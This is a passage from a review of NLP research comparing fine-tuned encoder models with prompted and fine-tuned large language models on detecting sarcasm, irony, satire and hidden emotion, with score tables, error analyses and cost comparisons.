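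Overall, the added sentences did not improve sarcasm detection. They helped only with sarcasm whose literal and intended sentiments are opposites, and they mostly distracted the classifier on non-sarcastic texts. COMET often supplied the wrong knowledge, so the result doesn't show that background knowledge is unimportant. *Detecting Emotional Incongruity of Sarcasm by Commonsense Reasoning* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a large language model with a search step to find the missing background. To test whether missing knowledge causes the errors, researchers could have people write the one fact that each remark depends on, such as that nobody welcomes a broken build, and give it to the classifier. If the classifier still took the praise literally, lack of that fact could not be the cause.

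## Comparison with large generative models

If encoders fail because they are too small or were trained on too little text, large generative models such as GPT-5 and Gemini should do better, since they have far more parameters than BERT and were trained on far more text. Researchers usually test these models without fine-tuning, by prompting them for a label. This makes the effect of size hard to isolate, because a fine-tuned encoder was trained on thousands of examples of how a dataset's raters use each label, while a prompted model is usually given none.

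### Prompted models and the raters' labels

In 2025, Takenaka compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o on Japanese social media posts. The reported mean F1 was 0.662 for the large DeBERTa and 0.527 for GPT-4o, but the printed scores for the eight emotions average 0.649 and 0.540, so the gap may be a little smaller. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on joy (0.794 against 0.781) and about level on anger, but far behind on trust (0.269 against 0.496).

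A model's accuracy and F1 on a label, together with the label's frequency, determine how often the model used it. If the test posts resemble the full dataset, GPT-4o found trust in about 12 per cent of them, compared with 4 per cent in the gold labels, and sadness in about 17 per cent, compared with 26 per cent. The gold labels average three readers' ratings of intensity, so a post in which only one reader saw mild trust counts as having none. GPT-4o's prompt defined each emotion in a sentence but gave no examples and didn't say how strong a feeling had to be, whereas DeBERTa could learn the required strength from about 34,000 training posts. Much of GPT-4o's deficit may therefore come from using different criteria for trust and sadness, not from misunderstanding the posts.

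The wording of a prompt can matter even more. *CHEER-Ekman* includes a task in which a model decides whether a sentence shows an emotion through the body, as in "my stomach churned in disgust". Fine-tuned BERT had a macro-averaged F1 of 83.5 per cent. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, scored 37.2 with a technical prompt and 66.7 with a plainer one. A DeepSeek model of the same size rose from 32.6 to 74.2 with the same change. Most of the gap between each model's lower score and BERT's was therefore due to the prompt's wording.

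In a second task, naming the emotion, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 31.6 when asked directly. The researchers then showed it sentences in groups of four and asked which one expressed a given emotion most and which least. With at least 36 comparisons per sentence, its score rose to 50.6, just above fine-tuned BERT's 49.6.

### Separating size from fine-tuning

A cleaner comparison tests the same generative model before and after fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, October 2026) does this for satire, which often relies on irony and exaggeration. The models had to decide whether single sentences from Romanian news sites were satirical. The researchers also made versions that mixed in English, German, French or Italian, and people checked a small set of these. The table gives macro-averaged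 F1 in per cent.

| Model | Romanian sentences | Checked mixed-language sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, prompted | 70.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| RoMistral 7B, prompted | 41.2 | 35.7 |
| RoMistral 7B, fine-tuned | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 71.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5, prompted | not tested | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | not tested | 58.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, prompted | not tested | 59.1 |

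Fine-tuning raised Gemma's score by 8 to 11 points without changing the model's size. After fine-tuning, RoMistral, which has only 7 billion parameters, scored higher than every prompted model in the table. Part of RoMistral's gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which it often failed to do when prompted without fine-tuning.

The GPT-6 results need more caution. The 391 checked sentences are all variants of at most 50 originals, so they provide much less evidence than 391 independent sentences would. With 50 independent sentences, a score near 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The dataset also replaces the names of people, places and organisations with generic tags, which would prevent a large model from using background information about them. For example, a sentence about a politician may be absurd only to a reader who knows which politician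 it is.

*SarcasmReasoner* (2026) reports a similar result for sarcasm in video. A 7-billion-parameter model further trained on the task outperformed a prompted 30-billion-parameter model on both datasets. The larger model's F1 scores were 63.1 and 64.5 per cent, below those of older supervised methods.

Size helps when other things are roughly equal. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, as in "I feel afraid". They hid the emotion words and had 14 models guess them. Accuracy rose with size in every model family they tested. Gemma 2, for example, guessed the exact word 7.8 per cent of the time with 2 billion parameters, 22.3 per cent with 9 billion and 26.8 per cent with 27 billion.

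Across model families, size did not reliably predict performance. RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters and no fine-tuning, found the exact word 31.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 31.3 per cent. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in blanks, so the task suits it unusually well. GPT-4o scored higher on a looser measure, which compares the basic emotions that a dictionary associates with the model's word and the correct one, with an F1 of 0.711 against RoBERTa's 0.658.

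A model's word can be marked wrong in this test and still be a reasonable reading of the post. Three emotion experts compared the writer's word with GPT-4o's in 213 posts where the two words belonged to different basic emotions. They didn't know which word was the writer's. In this comparison, GPT-4o was also given four similar examples for each post. A majority of the experts preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 posts and the writer's in 89. The experts often disagreed with each other (kappa was 0.21), so both words were probably plausible in many posts.

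Kotaprolu and colleagues found almost no benefit from model size in their longer scenarios. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a macro-averaged F1 of 50.2 per cent, while Gemma 2 with 9 billion had 50.6 per cent. These are older open models, and the trained annotators agreed only moderately on the labels, which limits how much a better model could gain.

### Hidden emotion in conversation

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested hidden emotion separately. They define it as a feeling that differs from what the words literally say because the speaker is being sarcastic, passive-aggressive or polite to save face. In one item, Mary asks her husband why he deleted his messages to an ex-girlfriend, and he says he was only clearing his phone's memory. She replies, "You guys are chatting so happily, do you want me to avoid it?"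 The gold label is dissatisfaction and anger.

The test has 60 such conversations, 40 with one correct emotion and 20 with more than one. The model chooses from a list of 62 emotions, and its answer must match the experts' label exactly, so a near-synonym counts as wrong. Another 60 items, scored the same way, test apparent emotion, which the speaker conveys openly in a first-person account. The models in this table all date from 2025, and the scores are percentages.

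| Model | Apparent, Chinese | Hidden, Chinese | Apparent, English | Hidden, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3 | 57.2 | 59.7 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.0 | 48.2 | 57.2 | 33.3 |

All nine models in the study scored lower on hidden emotion in both languages, but they were tested on the same 60 items, so their results are not independent confirmations. GPT-5's 9-point difference in Chinese is small enough to come from the choice of items, while its 28-point difference in English is too large for that.

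It's less clear why English was so much harder. Lv and colleagues chose the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese, and some distinctions between them may be lost in translation. But the apparent-emotion items use the same list, and GPT-5 lost only 7 points on those. The conversations may also depend on Chinese conventions about indirectness, so English-speaking readers might miss the expected emotion too. The paper reports no human scores, so this is untested.

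One of their examples shows a different error from taking praise literally. A senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it. The colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The gold label is aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models selected grievance. They detected that the question wasn't a neutral request but misclassified resistance as hurt. This resembles Keeman's finding that generative models detect emotion more reliably than they identify which emotion it is.

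### Irony and implicature in late 2026

Newer models do much better when they have to choose what a speaker meant. In *PILAPS* (November 2026), Cao, Korhonen and Liu report results for eight models in English and Chinese. The hardest part of their test uses dialogue from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. Each language has 20 scenes with irony and 20 in which a speaker implies something by breaking one of Grice's conversational maxims. The model picks one of four or five interpretations. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions.

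| Percentage correct | Irony, English | Irony, Chinese | Implied meaning, English | Implied meaning, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 85 | 90 | 79 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95 | 95 | 87 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 78 | 65 | 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 85 | 52 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48 | 35 | 47 | 23 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash matched or exceeded the native speakers on irony in both languages. Its score of 95 per cent means 19 scenes out of 20, so the true figure could be as low as about 75 per cent. The test still shows that a text-trained model can interpret irony. More capable models than Gemini 3.5 Flash were available by the end of 2026, so its scores aren't the current limit. Llama 3.3 is larger than Qwen3-32B but did worse in every column, another sign that parameter count alone doesn't determine the result.

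The models may have seen the scripts during training. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes to make them harder to recognise, but kept the original lines. Having seen the scripts probably helps a model only a little with irony, because the researchers wrote the answer options themselves. In a third set of scenes, about humour, the correct answer is the original punchline, so a model could recognise it. Gemini's lead over people was larger on the humour scenes, at 12 points in English and 18 in Chinese, as exposure to the scripts would predict.

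A simpler test has 718 short exchanges in each language. In each exchange, someone answers a question indirectly, and the model decides whether the answer means yes or no, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 86 per cent of the time in English and 89 per cent in Chinese. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time in English and 48 per cent in Chinese.

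The weaker models often chose the literal reading. Across all eight models, literal answers made up 76 per cent of the errors on Chinese irony, compared with 15 per cent of the native speakers' errors. The native speakers' figure is imprecise because they made only about 20 errors. In English the figures were closer, at 54 per cent for the models and 45 per cent for the native speakers.

These results are compatible with the low scores for hidden emotion. Choosing among four or five interpretations is much easier than matching one of 62 emotion labels, and the models in the two studies come from different years. Someone can also understand that Mary's offer is sarcastic and still hesitate between anger, dissatisfaction and jealousy. Testing the newest models and native speakers of both languages on the hidden-emotion test would show how much of the gap in scores comes from progress in the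 models and how much from differences between the tasks.

### What generative models get wrong

Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales (2026), in *Beyond the Rabbit Hole*, studied posts by people whose relatives or friends had come to believe the QAnon conspiracy theory. They used GPT-4o mini to detect anger, fear, sadness and disgust in the writers, and checked it on 100 posts that two of the researchers had labelled independently. In 27 cases the two researchers agreed with each other but not with the model. Doan and colleagues sorted these into four groups, which the table compares with Imran's 67 shared encoder errors.

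| GPT-4o mini's errors | Number | Closest category in Imran's study |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion belongs to somebody the writer quotes or describes | 9 | Pragmatics, 7 of 67 |
| Emotional vocabulary comes from the topic | 8 | None |
| The model misreads sarcasm, idiom or a rhetorical question | 6 | Figurative language, 9 of 67 |
| The writer implies a feeling without naming it | 4 | Implicit polarity, 18 of 67 |

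In the first group, a father angrily accuses his daughter of unfairly calling him racist. The model assigned his disgust to the daughter, who was mainly sad. Long family stories contain many people with strong feelings, so they offer far more chances for this error than a short GitHub comment does.

The shortcut explanation seems to fit the second group, even though the model was not fine-tuned on emotion labels. In one post, a mother threatens relatives and wishes illness on people who voted differently. The model identified fear, although the writer sounded weary and contemptuous. The instruction in the prompt not to infer emotions from the topic alone evidently didn't prevent this error.

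The large generative models differ most clearly from the encoders in the kind of error they make. Of GPT-4o mini's 27 errors, 24 were false alarms, while 58 of the encoders' 67 were missed emotions. This difference may have little to do with how well the models understand the text. Each emotion was rare in Imran's training data, which favoured answering "no", whereas GPT-4o mini was prompted to report an emotion expressed at least once in a long post. The Llama model in *CHEER-Ekman* also made mostly false alarms (93 per cent of its errors), for instance by taking "a straw that broke my back" as emotion shown through the body.

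Some of the sorting is debatable. Only three of the 27 errors were missed emotions, so at least one of the four in the last group must be a different kind of error. In the third group, a writer sarcastically blamed several public figures for a family estrangement, and the model detected anger. The researchers counted this as wrong because the writer had named sadness a few lines earlier, but many people in that position would be both sad and angry. The best example of a real failure involves a health worker who described putting COVID patients on ventilators and trying to protect an infant son from unvaccinated relatives. The model missed the fear, which the writer conveyed only by describing these events.

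Doan and colleagues also ran a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on GoEmotions on the same 100 posts. Its average kappa was 0.03 with one researcher and 0.04 with the other, compared with 0.71 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For anger and disgust, kappa was exactly zero, as it would be if the classifier always answered "no". GoEmotions comments have at most 30 tokens, whereas these posts have at least 50 words and often many more. The result is good evidence against using such a classifier on long stories without adjustment, but a lower cut-off or sentence-by-sentence labelling might have improved agreement considerably.

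Kotaprolu and colleagues also found that every older open model missed trust in at least 1,133 scenarios, about half of those with that label. In one, Keisha comforts a stranger's crying baby and offers to hold it. The model described her behaviour as caring but found "no direct indication that Keisha feels trust". Many readers would agree, since the mother is the one who has to trust somebody. Agreement among the annotators on trust was also low, with a kappa of 0.27. On the Japanese posts, by contrast, GPT-4o found trust about three times as often as the readers did. Both mismatches probably reflect how vaguely the label is defined.

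### Step-by-step prompting

Asking a model to reason before it answers has mostly failed to improve emotion recognition, though it often helps with arithmetic and might seem well suited to Bonard and Cortal's detective analysis. When Shu and colleagues told seven models to think step by step, average accuracy at restoring the hidden emotion word fell from 21.0 to 17.1 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, from 31.3 to 31.0 per cent. Some of the average loss came from formatting, because the share of usable answers from the three Gemma models dropped from 99.9 to 76 per cent. Kotaprolu and colleagues also found no overall benefit, as average F1 was 46.1 per cent with reasoning and 47.3 without.

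*CHEER-Ekman* reports that step-by-step prompts helped, but its comparison doesn't establish this. The paper compares small models using step-by-step reasoning with large models that didn't use it, and doesn't give the small models' scores on the same task without it.

Cao and colleagues tried two kinds of reasoning prompt. General step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the proportion of errors that were literal readings. A prompt to consider what the speaker thinks and intends lowered that proportion, and improved accuracy in both languages for four of the eight models. However, some of the remaining errors shifted from literal readings to wrong non-literal ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly worse with both prompts. The researchers had switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so these results provide little evidence about models trained to reason at length.

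### Why encoders remain in use

Encoders need much less computation than large generative models. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token, which is 0.25 billion for RoBERTa and 140 billion for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Llama therefore needs about 560 times as much computation per token, yet RoBERTa restored more of the hidden emotion words (31.8 against 26.4 per cent). Shu and colleagues call such encoders a cost-effective alternative because of their size, though they didn't measure running costs. Step-by-step reasoning and repeated comparisons widen the difference, because the generative model must process many more tokens for each text.

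The other advantage is accuracy when there is enough labelled data. DeBERTa on the Japanese posts and BERT on the bodily expressions both matched the raters' labels more closely than much larger prompted models did. A company that sorts millions of messages into a fixed set of categories benefits from both the accuracy and the low cost. A fine-tuned generative model may be even more accurate, as it was for Romanian satire, but it saves much less money.

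For a small or unusual collection, labelling can cost more than computation. Doan and colleagues had 12,747 posts and used GPT-4o mini because training a classifier would have required too much manual annotation. They still needed people to label 100 posts to find out how often the model confused a relative's anger with the writer's.
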